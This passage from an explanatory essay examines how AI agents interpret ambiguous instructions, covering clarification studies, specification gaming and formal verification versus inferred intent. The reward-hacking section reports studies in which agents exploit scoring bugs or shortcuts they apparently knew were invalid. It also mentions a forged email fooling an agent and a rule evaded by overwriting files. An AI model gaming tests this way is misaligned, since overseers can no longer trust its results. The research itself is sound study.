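
The number of comparisons is also routine for modern hardware. With 100,000 tokens, each attention operation involves about 5 billion pairs, the same number as for the imaginary person with 100,000 beliefs. The model never goes through every set of three, but one layer can combine the email with the news that the inquiry is still open, and a later layer can combine the result with the manager's instruction. Whether this happens depends on training, because a network with a fixed number of layers can't try every combination.

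Some models save time by having each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens. Something must then choose which ones, so Fodor's point about filters applies here too. The method of choosing is learned rather than written by hand, but it can still leave out the email.

A system that can use a fact may still give it the wrong weight. Arai and Ren cite evidence that irrelevant details easily distract models, and in their own results models gave too much weight to the word "confidently". Transformers can therefore fail by using irrelevant facts, which is a different problem from that of encapsulated systems, which fail because they can't access the relevant ones.

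A transformer can use only the facts in its text and what it learned in training. It may have learned that firms under a tax inquiry usually have to keep their records, but if nobody supplies the legal department's email, it can find that email only by searching the firm's mail, and it has to start that search itself.

### Specialised parts inside models

A system can be open as a whole and still contain specialised parts. Psychologists built the items that Hu's team used partly to find out whether people use one skill or several to understand implied meaning. Language models score unevenly on these items. GPT-5, for example, got 92 per cent of the Quality items right but only 66 per cent of the Quantity items. Such gaps could reflect separate skills, but a single process would also produce them if some kinds of item were harder or less common in its training data.

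Looking inside the models gives more direct evidence. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network to 18 language models, looking for units that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words. Switching those units off badly damaged performance on language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did not. The team then looked for units specialised in reasoning about minds and found them in some models, but the results varied a lot between models.

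That study offers some evidence that language models have specialised parts, though the evidence is stronger for language than for reasoning about minds. It doesn't identify a part that works out what speakers mean. Research on abduction has made less progress. Salimi and colleagues say the study of how abduction works inside language models is in its early stages. They list as open questions which attention operations help to generate explanations, which help to evaluate them, and whether abduction uses different mechanisms from deduction.

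Mixture-of-experts models, such as those DeepSeek makes, have separate parts by design. A small component sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called "experts". But these experts aren't encapsulated as Fodor's modules are, because attention has already mixed in information from the rest of the text by the time a token reaches one. The output of an expert that handled only the words "clear out" could still depend on the legal department's email.

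## What AI agents do with instructions that leave things unsaid

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It might search the web, edit files or place orders, checking the result of each step before choosing the next. In a multiple-choice test of implied meaning, the model picks the best reading from a list, but an agent given the manager's instruction has to do something with the reports without such a list.

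Suppose the agent shreds reports that she wanted to keep. It might have wrongly concluded that she wanted them gone, despite contrary evidence in the legal department's email. It might not have noticed that her instruction was unclear, and picked one reading without asking. Or it might have recognised that she wanted the reports kept and shredded them anyway, perhaps because somebody was scoring it on how much shelf space it freed.

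*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives examples of the first two failures. In one, an agent told to "request $30 from Daniel" sends him $30, a plain misreading. In the other, an agent told only to "handle" some requests pays overdue tickets, although the user might have wanted to reject them or just hear about them.

The paper ends up shredded in all three cases, but the remedies differ. An agent that misreads people needs more facts or better reasoning, and an agent that overlooks an ambiguity needs to ask. Neither remedy helps much when the agent already knows what the manager wants.

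### Facts the agent could have looked up

Instructions often leave out details that the agent could find by looking. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a shopping agent to order the items on a checklist in an email. The online cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. If the agent orders everything in the cart, it buys those too, but it can leave them out if it checks the cart first.

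Jiang and colleagues examined failures by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in two simulated environments. AppWorld has nine everyday apps, including email and shopping, and ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text. For 30 failed attempts from each, they checked whether the agent had the information it needed when it acted.

| What went wrong | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never gathered the information | 11 | 8 |
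| The agent had seen the information but acted against it | 10 | 20 |
| Something else | 9 | 2 |

In one AppWorld task, the user wanted a payment card deleted from all her apps. The agent deleted it from one and never checked whether the others had it. It could have checked, but because it didn't, it was in the same position as Fodor's encapsulated systems. In the other common failure, the relevant fact was already in the model's text but had too little effect on what the agent did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happens when the fact is many steps back or buried in a long response from an app. The samples are small, and another language model classified the AppWorld failures, so the proportions are rough.

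The remedy, also called ACCORD, adds a second agent that steps in before any action that would change something, such as placing an order or deleting a file. It reviews what the first agent has seen and looks up missing facts, using only commands that can't alter anything. Then it either approves the action or blocks it and points to the conflicting evidence. On the harder AppWorld tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0 to 62.6 per cent.

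Having the model criticise and revise its own proposed actions didn't have the same benefit, and on the easier AppWorld tasks it slightly lowered the success rate, from 63.7 to 60.1 per cent. Extra facts seem to matter more than further deliberation. In the manager's office, the second agent might search the firm's mail before allowing any shredding, but the search wouldn't help if she had never written down what she wanted.

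### Noticing that an instruction is unclear

When the answer isn't available anywhere, the agent has to notice that it is missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to test whether language models do this. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

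Most of the models identified roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, but they hardly ever asked what the user meant when they had to answer. The Claude models asked most often, but for at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant passages from Wikipedia made clarifying questions even rarer, although such passages can't show, for example, which film the user has in mind.

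Su and Cardie conclude that the models can recognize ambiguity that they don't mention in their answers. They suggest that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, and that models therefore learn not to express doubt. But the gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". Asking a model to judge ambiguity also strongly hints that there may be some. A quick answer about the wrong *Annie* does little harm, because the user can just ask again. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which are old by 2026.

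Guessing wrong matters more for deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what users of these agents leave unsaid. Three junior researchers used one such agent for two weeks and rephrased their questions when the answers disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The added information was most often the scope of the question, such as a period or a group of people (45 per cent of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37 per cent) and preferences about the answer (33 per cent).

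Wen and colleagues then removed these kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. The table shows the results for one test of 499 questions when they removed as much of this information as they could. The scores measure how well each report met the needs expressed in the original question, with 1 as the maximum.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Score, full question | Score, stripped question |
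|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

No one could work out details that the question no longer contained, so the lower scores don't show that the agents reason badly about intentions. Their mistake was to write a long report without finding out the missing details. In one case, the full question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu's report was largely about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the study, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as they did with the full questions, so a user who checked the references would find little wrong even if the report answered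 a different question from the one they meant.

"Showed no awareness" describes only what was visible in the agents' reasoning and answers. Given Su and Cardie's results, some of these agents might have recognised the gap if asked. Stating an assumption didn't reliably improve the answers. For three of the four kinds of stripped question, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs with no sign of awareness, perhaps because the agents mainly noticed the worst gaps. A stated assumption at least lets the reader of a written report see what went wrong, but it is much less useful to the manager on Friday morning, when the reports have already been destroyed.

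### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about everything would be no help, because answering would take the manager as long as clearing out the reports herself. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a question is worth asking. In their game, a partner gives the model instructions for building structures out of coloured blocks, sometimes leaving out the colour or the number. The natural assumption is that the missing detail matches the structure the model has just built.

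One partner, Pia, leaves out a detail only when the natural assumption about it is correct. The other, Lisa, also leaves out details when it isn't. Each partner gives 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete, and the natural assumption is right for only 4 of Lisa's 12. The model gains 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question. After each attempt it finds out what the partner wanted, so it can learn which partner to trust.

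If p is the probability that the natural assumption is right, a builder who relies on it earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A builder who asks and gets a reliable answer earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, so asking is better than guessing whenever p, the chance of guessing correctly, is below 0.75. With Pia, p is 1, so asking wastes 5 points. With Lisa, p is one third, so a builder who guesses loses 3.3 points on average. Once the builder knows both partners, it should ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and Pia about none.

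| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this. Gemini asked both partners about nearly everything. GPT-5.1 asked almost nothing, even though it had been the most sensitive to Lisa's unreliability in an earlier version of the game, where models rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Its ratings for incomplete instructions were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude.

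People did somewhat better in a related experiment, although they had less reason to ask because nobody answered their questions. Half of them asked none. The other 40 asked Lisa questions on 37 per cent of trials and Pia on 27.5 per cent.

Once an agent has decided to ask, it must also choose a good question. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a standard measure called expected information gain:

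gain = H(before) − average H(after the answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two possible intentions, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when both intentions are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In the earlier example where the manager turned left with a box of reports, the probability that she wanted them deleted was 0.62, which gives an entropy of 0.96 bits. If the assistant asks "Delete or archive?", her answer should remove all the uncertainty, for a gain of 0.96 bits. If the assistant asks "Can you tell me more about the reports?" and she says they are the ones by the window, the probability stays at 0.62 and the gain is zero.

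The gain doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake. In the earlier example, the assistant's best choice without asking was to archive, which would waste an average of 0.62 hours, or about 37 minutes, so a question is worth asking if it takes less time than that. If either mistake wasted only a few seconds, the same question would still yield 0.96 bits but wouldn't be worth interrupting her for.

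Calculating the expected gain exactly would mean considering every goal the user might have and every answer she might give, which is impractical. Deng and colleagues instead trained a small language model on tasks whose true goal they already knew. They rewarded each question according to how much a simulated user's answer raised the probability the model assigned to the true goal. They then used this model to ask questions for five different agents doing customer-service tasks. The agents' success rate rose by 3.7 per cent on average, but they took 0.3 extra steps per task.

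In one of their comparisons, the agent completed 15.4 per cent of tasks without help and 17.8 per cent with the trained questioner. When the researchers instead trained the questioner to get high ratings for question quality from another language model, success fell to 13.2 per cent. These results fit the idea that a question can sound sensible without yielding any information. But the comparison used only 165 tasks, and the agent failed most of them in every version, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

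Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also trained a model to decide when to ask. They gave it a bonus for asking about ambiguous questions, and a penalty for not asking about them or for asking about clear ones. One of their tests uses questions about financial tables, such as one about a company's losses that doesn't specify which of two years the user means. When free to choose whether to ask, an untrained model asked about ambiguous questions less often (33 per cent) than clear ones (41 per cent). After training, the figures were 87 per cent for ambiguous questions and 26 per cent for clear ones.

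This is a big improvement, but only about 16 per cent of the questions in that collection are ambiguous. At these rates, for every 1,000 user questions, the trained model would ask about 140 necessary clarifying questions and 218 unnecessary ones. Li and colleagues also relied on labels that marked each question as ambiguous or clear. The manager's instruction has no fixed label, because the legal department's email could make it clear and a later email could make it unclear again.

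### Doing something else anyway

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way the people who set the task didn't want. It can result from a misunderstanding, if the agent assumes people care only about the score. But researchers have also found agents that seem to recognise they are defeating the task's purpose and carry on.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to write programs that made predictions from data. The agents could see their programs' scores on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score without improving predictions on new cases, and a second, hidden test exposed any program that relied on it. Two language models judged every submission, and 57.1 per cent of their verdicts were that the agent had engaged in reward hacking.

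In half of the runs, the instructions said nothing about shortcuts and stressed getting the best score. An agent that took the shortcut in those runs might have thought it was doing what the user wanted. In the other half, the instructions explicitly warned against relying on this sort of flaw in the data. With the warning, the rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62 to 38 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51 to 59. Some agents may not have realised that the warning applied to what they were doing, but it is hard to argue that they hadn't been told what the user wanted.

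Prasad and colleagues had another language model look for signs of awareness in the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking. Six of the seven agents showed some in at least 88 per cent of these runs. The exception, Kimi K2.5, showed none in 47 per cent of its 34 runs. But the remarks counted as awareness varied. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78 per cent of its runs and questioned its validity in only 1 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43 and 35 per cent. An agent that presents a shortcut as a success has noticed it but may see nothing wrong with it. Runs in which an agent questioned the shortcut but submitted it anyway, which were common for Claude and very rare for DeepSeek, are better evidence that the agent recognised the intention and acted against it.

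METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had described similar behaviour a year earlier. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring of METR's tasks and then, when asked, disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users didn't want it. METR concluded that the models weren't failing to understand their users. Reminding a model of the user's intentions doesn't always help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports a reward-hacking rate of 80 per cent for one task with its original prompt, and 95 per cent when the prompt told the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The increase might be chance if there were few runs, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem.

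Most of these results depend on somebody's judgment about what counts as reward hacking. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this by planting ways to cheat in text-based games and recording automatically whether a model used them. Most models cheated more often as the games got harder. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the researchers raised the difficulty by allowing fewer guesses. This doesn't make the rules harder to understand, so misreading can't easily explain the increase in cheating. Forbidding cheating reduced it for all five models in that experiment but didn't eliminate it.

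In a wider comparison of 12 models, Roth and colleagues recorded cheating in 17 per cent of runs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 9.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 8.5 per cent. In the prediction tasks of Prasad and colleagues, the same two models had rates of 69 and 50 per cent. The two studies measured different things, but such a wide gap suggests that reward hacking depends heavily on the situation. The manager could not predict from either figure what a model is likely to do with her reports.

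A system can understand an instruction and still act against it, because training sometimes rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. MIRI recounts a harmless case at OpenAI, where an automated scoring system used in training happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, and their answers were then used to train later models, which did the same. A model could understand a request correctly and still bring up goblins that nobody had asked for.

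### Whether a model's statements explain its actions

METR's conclusion relies partly on what models said about their own behaviour, but those statements can be interpreted another way. When a model is asked afterwards whether the user would have wanted the exploit, it may work out the correct answer only then, from the record of what it did. Its answer doesn't show that it had made that judgment, or was influenced by it, when it chose the exploit. Training may also have made it likely to apologise for anything a user seems unhappy about. On this view, it is misleading to say that the model knew what the user wanted and ignored it, because it can recognise the intention when asked without necessarily using that knowledge when it acts.

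The same could be true of the models that identified ambiguous questions but didn't ask about them, since Su and Cardie had them judge the questions and answer them in separate runs. GPT-5.1's confidence ratings also came from a different version of the block game, in which it couldn't ask questions.

What a model writes before it acts is better evidence of its reasons. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models could use clues to reach an answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect what the model was doing. An agent that writes "this wouldn't work on new data" while choosing its method has therefore given some evidence about its reasons. But METR's finding covers only clues that take some working out. An agent might take a simple shortcut without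 mentioning it, and even one that mentions it might not have considered whether the user would object.

In a further test, Prasad and colleagues required agents to state whether their method was valid, and briefly justify the answer, each time they recorded an experiment. If agents took shortcuts only because they never considered validity, this should have reduced reward hacking. But the rate was about 56 per cent both with the extra step (40 of 71 runs) and without it (35 of 63). Some agents may have wrongly labelled their shortcuts as valid, so the result doesn't prove that they knew the shortcuts were invalid.

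Whichever interpretation is right, an agent that infers intentions better won't necessarily comply with them. A model could correctly infer from the email and the tax inquiry that the manager wants her reports archived, but this protects the reports only if the agent acts on that conclusion. A test that asks the model what she meant can't show whether the agent will.

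## Aligning AI with intentions or with formal specifications

An agent that can work out what the manager wants may still do something else, so she might prefer not to rely on its understanding. She could give it a formal specification, like the earlier one about files dated before 2019, and a machine could check exactly whether the agent had met it. Or she could ask the agent to infer what she means and do that. It could then act sensibly in situations she never considered, but she would have no exact test of whether it had.

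### Why specifications fall short

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't rescue his mother from a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He can keep adding conditions, but he can only exclude disasters he has thought of, and people rarely consider plans that would horrify them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

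The Outcome Pump is dangerous because it can bring about almost anything physically possible. A program that can only move files between two folders could follow a very short specification without doing much harm. Yudkowsky's argument gets stronger as a system gains more ways to reach its goal, and an agent with access to email, files and a payment account has a great many.

The problem has already appeared in a much simpler system, a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded for the points it earned. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts that the program learned to score highly by circling round targets worth points, without ever finishing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming. The designers wanted the boat to win and had assumed that points were a good enough measure of winning.

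More recent systems do this too. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many first-hand, and argue that training on internet-scale data hasn't solved the problem and can make it worse. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, point out that a badly designed reward isn't the only cause. A user's task description can also leave her intentions unclear, and the easiest plan that satisfies its wording may be one she would never have accepted.

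Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts and the rewards given to AI systems leave things out for largely the same reasons. The table lists several of these reasons, with invented examples from the audit.

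| Why a contract is incomplete | Counterpart in an AI system's reward | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | The designer didn't foresee it | A pipe bursts above the storeroom |
| Working out every term costs too much | Engineering every case costs too much | The firm has dozens of kinds of report |
| A court couldn't verify the condition | Nobody knows how to make a system learn it | "Keep anything that might matter later" |
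| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designer expects to revise the reward | The manager plans to check the first batch |
| A third party will settle disputes | A third party will fill the gaps | The legal department rules on doubtful files |

On this view, a faulty specification is normal rather than a sign of careless work. People manage with incomplete contracts because the written terms aren't the whole agreement. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, the firm could charge her, she might lose her job or her reputation, and she would feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

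Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn in a given situation. They think programming the robot with a list of such norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to those patients. Predicting what a community would condemn differs from learning what one person prefers, and this matters in the audit. If the manager wants the reports gone because they are evidence of fraud, an assistant that infers her intention perfectly and acts on it will help her destroy evidence.

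### Treating the written goal as evidence

A system could also keep the specification without treating it as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what she wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. The paper compares the designer to a speaker and the robot to a listener who reasons about why the speaker chose her words, as in the Rational Speech Act model.

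In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects only dirt, grass and targets, so her reward covers only those. The robot then comes across lava. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive in, because her reward doesn't penalize lava. With inverse reward design, it reasons as follows.

1. It takes the reward Alice wrote and a description of the surroundings she wrote it for.
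2. It works out how it would behave in those surroundings if it followed that reward.
3. For each aim she might really have had, it calculates how well that behaviour would have served the aim. The better the result, the likelier it is that someone with that aim would have written this reward.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each aim is.
5. It plans its route through the new surroundings with all the plausible aims in mind.

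The formula for the third step is

P(written reward | true aim) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average value, by the standard of the true aim, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the original surroundings. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.

Lava doesn't affect V because the original surroundings had none. Alice would have written the same reward whether she thought lava was terrible, harmless or wonderful, so her reward is no evidence about lava. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target is worth 20 points and each square the robot crosses subtracts 1. The straight route crosses 5 squares, one of them lava, and a detour crosses 9. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for a square of lava.

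| True value of lava | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −85 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +100 | 115 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |

A robot that compares the routes by their averages takes the straight one, as it would if lava were harmless. Uncertainty about the aim therefore makes the robot careful only if it also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it compare the worst case for each route, −85 for the straight route and 11 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

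In their simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when the robots had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw sensor readings per square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target.

One drawback of the method is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. The method also can't recover an aim that isn't among the candidates it considers, and it is slow in complicated surroundings because it has to solve a planning problem for each inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be a key part of any solution.

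The manager's specification about files dated before 2019 is much like Alice's reward. If none of the files was under a legal hold when the manager wrote it, "remove all the old files" and "remove all the old files except those under a hold" would have had the same result. An agent that reasoned like Alice's robot would realise that the manager's wording doesn't show what she wanted done with files under a hold, and would leave them alone or ask. But the robot had an exact map of the surroundings Alice had in mind. Nobody has a list of the situations the manager was thinking about, so the agent would have to infer those too, and it would need some concept of a legal hold before it could notice that a file under a hold was a new situation.

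### The dispute over language models

A language model has concepts like "legal hold" without anyone programming them in. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic about alignment. They had often illustrated the danger of AI with systems that followed a goal too literally. In a 2017 talk, for example, MIRI's Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. But Barnett wrote that GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked.

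Barnett was writing about the problem of producing an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good or bad any outcome is. An AI could understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. People often took Barnett to be accusing MIRI of having predicted that advanced AI wouldn't understand human values, which he explicitly denied. He thought that GPT-4's answers to moral questions were already close to an average person's, and that a later model could adequately serve as the function he described. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

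In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting an AI to pursue a particular goal, and that complex human values make this harder because there is more to get right. In his analogy, better understanding helps only as much as better ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that it was about how complex human values are, not about what an AI could fail to understand.

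Both sides can cite what MIRI wrote before language models became good at this. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI wrote that it isn't enough for a system to work out the intended goals, and compared such a system to people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for and go on using contraceptives. That supports Yudkowsky. But Barnett also quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". So MIRI thought specifying values would be hard, even if it considered motivation the harder problem.

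People also disagreed about how much a model's good judgement helps with alignment. A critic of Barnett's argument pointed out that a program could also get moral advice by phoning a random person, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger would be too slow and wouldn't know enough about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes it. Soares objected that sensible answers to everyday dilemmas don't identify goals that would remain good if a far more powerful system pursued them to the limit. This resembles the racing boat problem, where points were a reasonable measure of success until a system tried hard to maximise them.

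It also matters when an AI comes to understand human concepts. One commenter argued that MIRI had expected this to happen only around the time AI became superintelligent, too late for its developers to use that understanding. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't foresee such early progress with language. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay, argues that a model that understands "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in its development is more likely to develop motives based on those concepts. The essay contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't aim human motives directly at genetic fitness.

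Barnett's narrower claim has held up well, since models understand most ordinary requests. His further claim, that they usually do what people mean, fits conversation better than it fits the agents that noticed a shortcut was invalid and took it anyway. Those agents show that understanding intentions well isn't enough, especially when training rewards an automatic score, which is itself a specification that the model can game. They don't support the story of the broom, because they apparently understood the task. They also don't prove that motivation is as hard to shape as Yudkowsky believes, because rates of cheating vary a lot between models and situations.

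### The case for exact specifications

The manager can read a specification before the agent does anything, and she can show it to the legal department. An engineer may be able to prove that a program will always satisfy it. None of this is possible with an intention that the agent infers, and the inference can be wrong in several ways. The agent might misread her. Somebody might send it a forged email saying the legal department has withdrawn its order. Or an agent trained to free shelf space might favour whichever reading of "clear out" frees the most space.

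In the talk that Barnett criticised, Soares called precision "a virtue in real-world safety-critical software systems" and recommended starting with goals of limited scope instead of trying to solve all of morality first. But he didn't think people should write out all their values by hand, and he expected much of the important work to be in designing systems that learn them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes the most ambitious version of the formal approach. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof or other quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification. For the filing program, the world model would describe what each command does to the files, and the specification could be that no file on the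 list of legal holds ever disappears. If the verifier proved this for every sequence of commands the program can issue, the guarantee would hold however the program interpreted "clear out", and even if it was trying to cheat.

But the proof would be only as good as the model and the list. It wouldn't protect a file the legal department forgot to list, or a paper copy somebody carried to the shredder. Andrew Dickson makes a more general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of people and the physical world accurate enough to support strong guarantees about powerful AI. This is a serious problem for a system that deals with the public or runs a laboratory, but much less so for a file store, where software controls nearly everything that can happen.

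Somebody also has to write the specification, and language models can now help. Madeline Endres, Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues (2024), for instance, had models turn informal descriptions of what code should do into conditions that a machine can check, some of which exposed real bugs. But choosing a condition means working out what the person wanted, which is the inference the specification was supposed to replace.

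Suppose the manager says, "Don't let it destroy anything we still need." A language model might suggest three exact specifications. They give different results for some files, such as these two, neither of which is under a legal hold.

| Specification | Report from 2015 | Report from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file on the hold list | May delete | May delete |
| Never delete a file that is on the hold list or less than seven years old | May delete | Must keep |
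| Never delete anything | Must keep | Must keep |

A verifier could prove that a program satisfies any of the three specifications, but not which one she meant. She can settle that without reading any code, by saying what should happen to the two reports. If the 2015 report can go and the 2022 report must stay, she wants the second specification. But if she needs an old report for a lawsuit that nobody has mentioned, all three are wrong, since the third would keep that report but also everything she wants deleted. Her answers about these two files won't reveal the problem.

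AI companies mostly rely on their models to interpret what they are told. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the trouble of asking. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It also advises special caution before destructive actions, when stopping to get a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth it. Both documents set some limits that no user can override, but even these are written in ordinary language. They leave gaps, as contracts do, and the model has to fill them by working out what the company meant.

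### An interpreter, fixed rules and a person

A firm could combine the two approaches so that neither has to do the whole job.

1. A language model reads the instruction, searches the firm's records and proposes a plan, with the evidence for it.
2. A separate program checks each proposed action against fixed rules and blocks any that break them. The language model can't change the rules or reach the files any other way.
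3. If the manager couldn't undo an action, the system shows it to her and waits for her approval.

The rules only have to exclude some things that nobody should do based on an inference, and a list of those can be much shorter than a description of everything she values. This also weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because the system no longer has unlimited ways to reach its goal.

In the audit, the language model might find the legal department's email and propose moving the old reports to the archive. The rules allow that and the manager can reverse it, so the system moves them and tells her. If the model misses the email and proposes deletion, the second layer blocks the deletion of every file on the hold list. The system then asks her about the other files, and she can reply that she meant to archive them.

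The next table shows how the layers might deal with other errors.

| What goes wrong | Language model | Fixed rules | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legal department emailed staff but never updated the hold list | Catches it if it finds the email | Miss it | Catches it if she remembers the email |
| A forged email says the hold is over | Probably believes it | Block deletion, if only the legal department can edit the list | May believe it too |
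| She meant the boxes in the meeting room, not the computer files | Makes the error | Miss it, because archiving files is allowed | Catches it from the report, after the files have moved |
| She wants to destroy evidence | May understand her perfectly | Block it for files on the list | Approves it |
| The model overwrites files with blank pages to save space | Causes the problem | Catch it only if the rules cover overwriting | Misses it if the system treats overwriting as a minor edit |

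Each layer catches something that the others miss, but the layers don't fail independently. Suppose the language model proposes a harmful action in 5 per cent of cases, the rules miss 20 per cent of those, and the manager misses 30 per cent of what the rules miss. If the failures were independent, a harmful action would get through in 0.3 per cent of cases. Now suppose every layer fails in a fifth of the harmful cases because the crucial fact isn't recorded and the manager doesn't know it, while the rates above apply to the rest. The figure rises to about 1.2 per cent, four times as high. These numbers are invented, but any real estimate would have to allow for layers failing together.

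Confirmation also becomes less reliable the more often the system asks for it. A manager who has approved two hundred sensible plans will probably not read the next one closely, so the system should ask only before actions that are hard to undo. The request also has to describe what will happen in terms she can check. She could notice a mistake in "Delete 412 files, including 9 from the year under tax inquiry", but not in "Complete the clear-out?"

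Each fixed rule is still a small specification and can fail as other specifications do. A rule against deleting files still allows overwriting them, and an agent looking for a shortcut may discover this. The firm could forbid every change to an old file, but then the system couldn't obey a legal order to erase a customer's personal data. Someone has to be able to make exceptions, and when the manager may want to hide something, that person should be neither the manager nor the agent.
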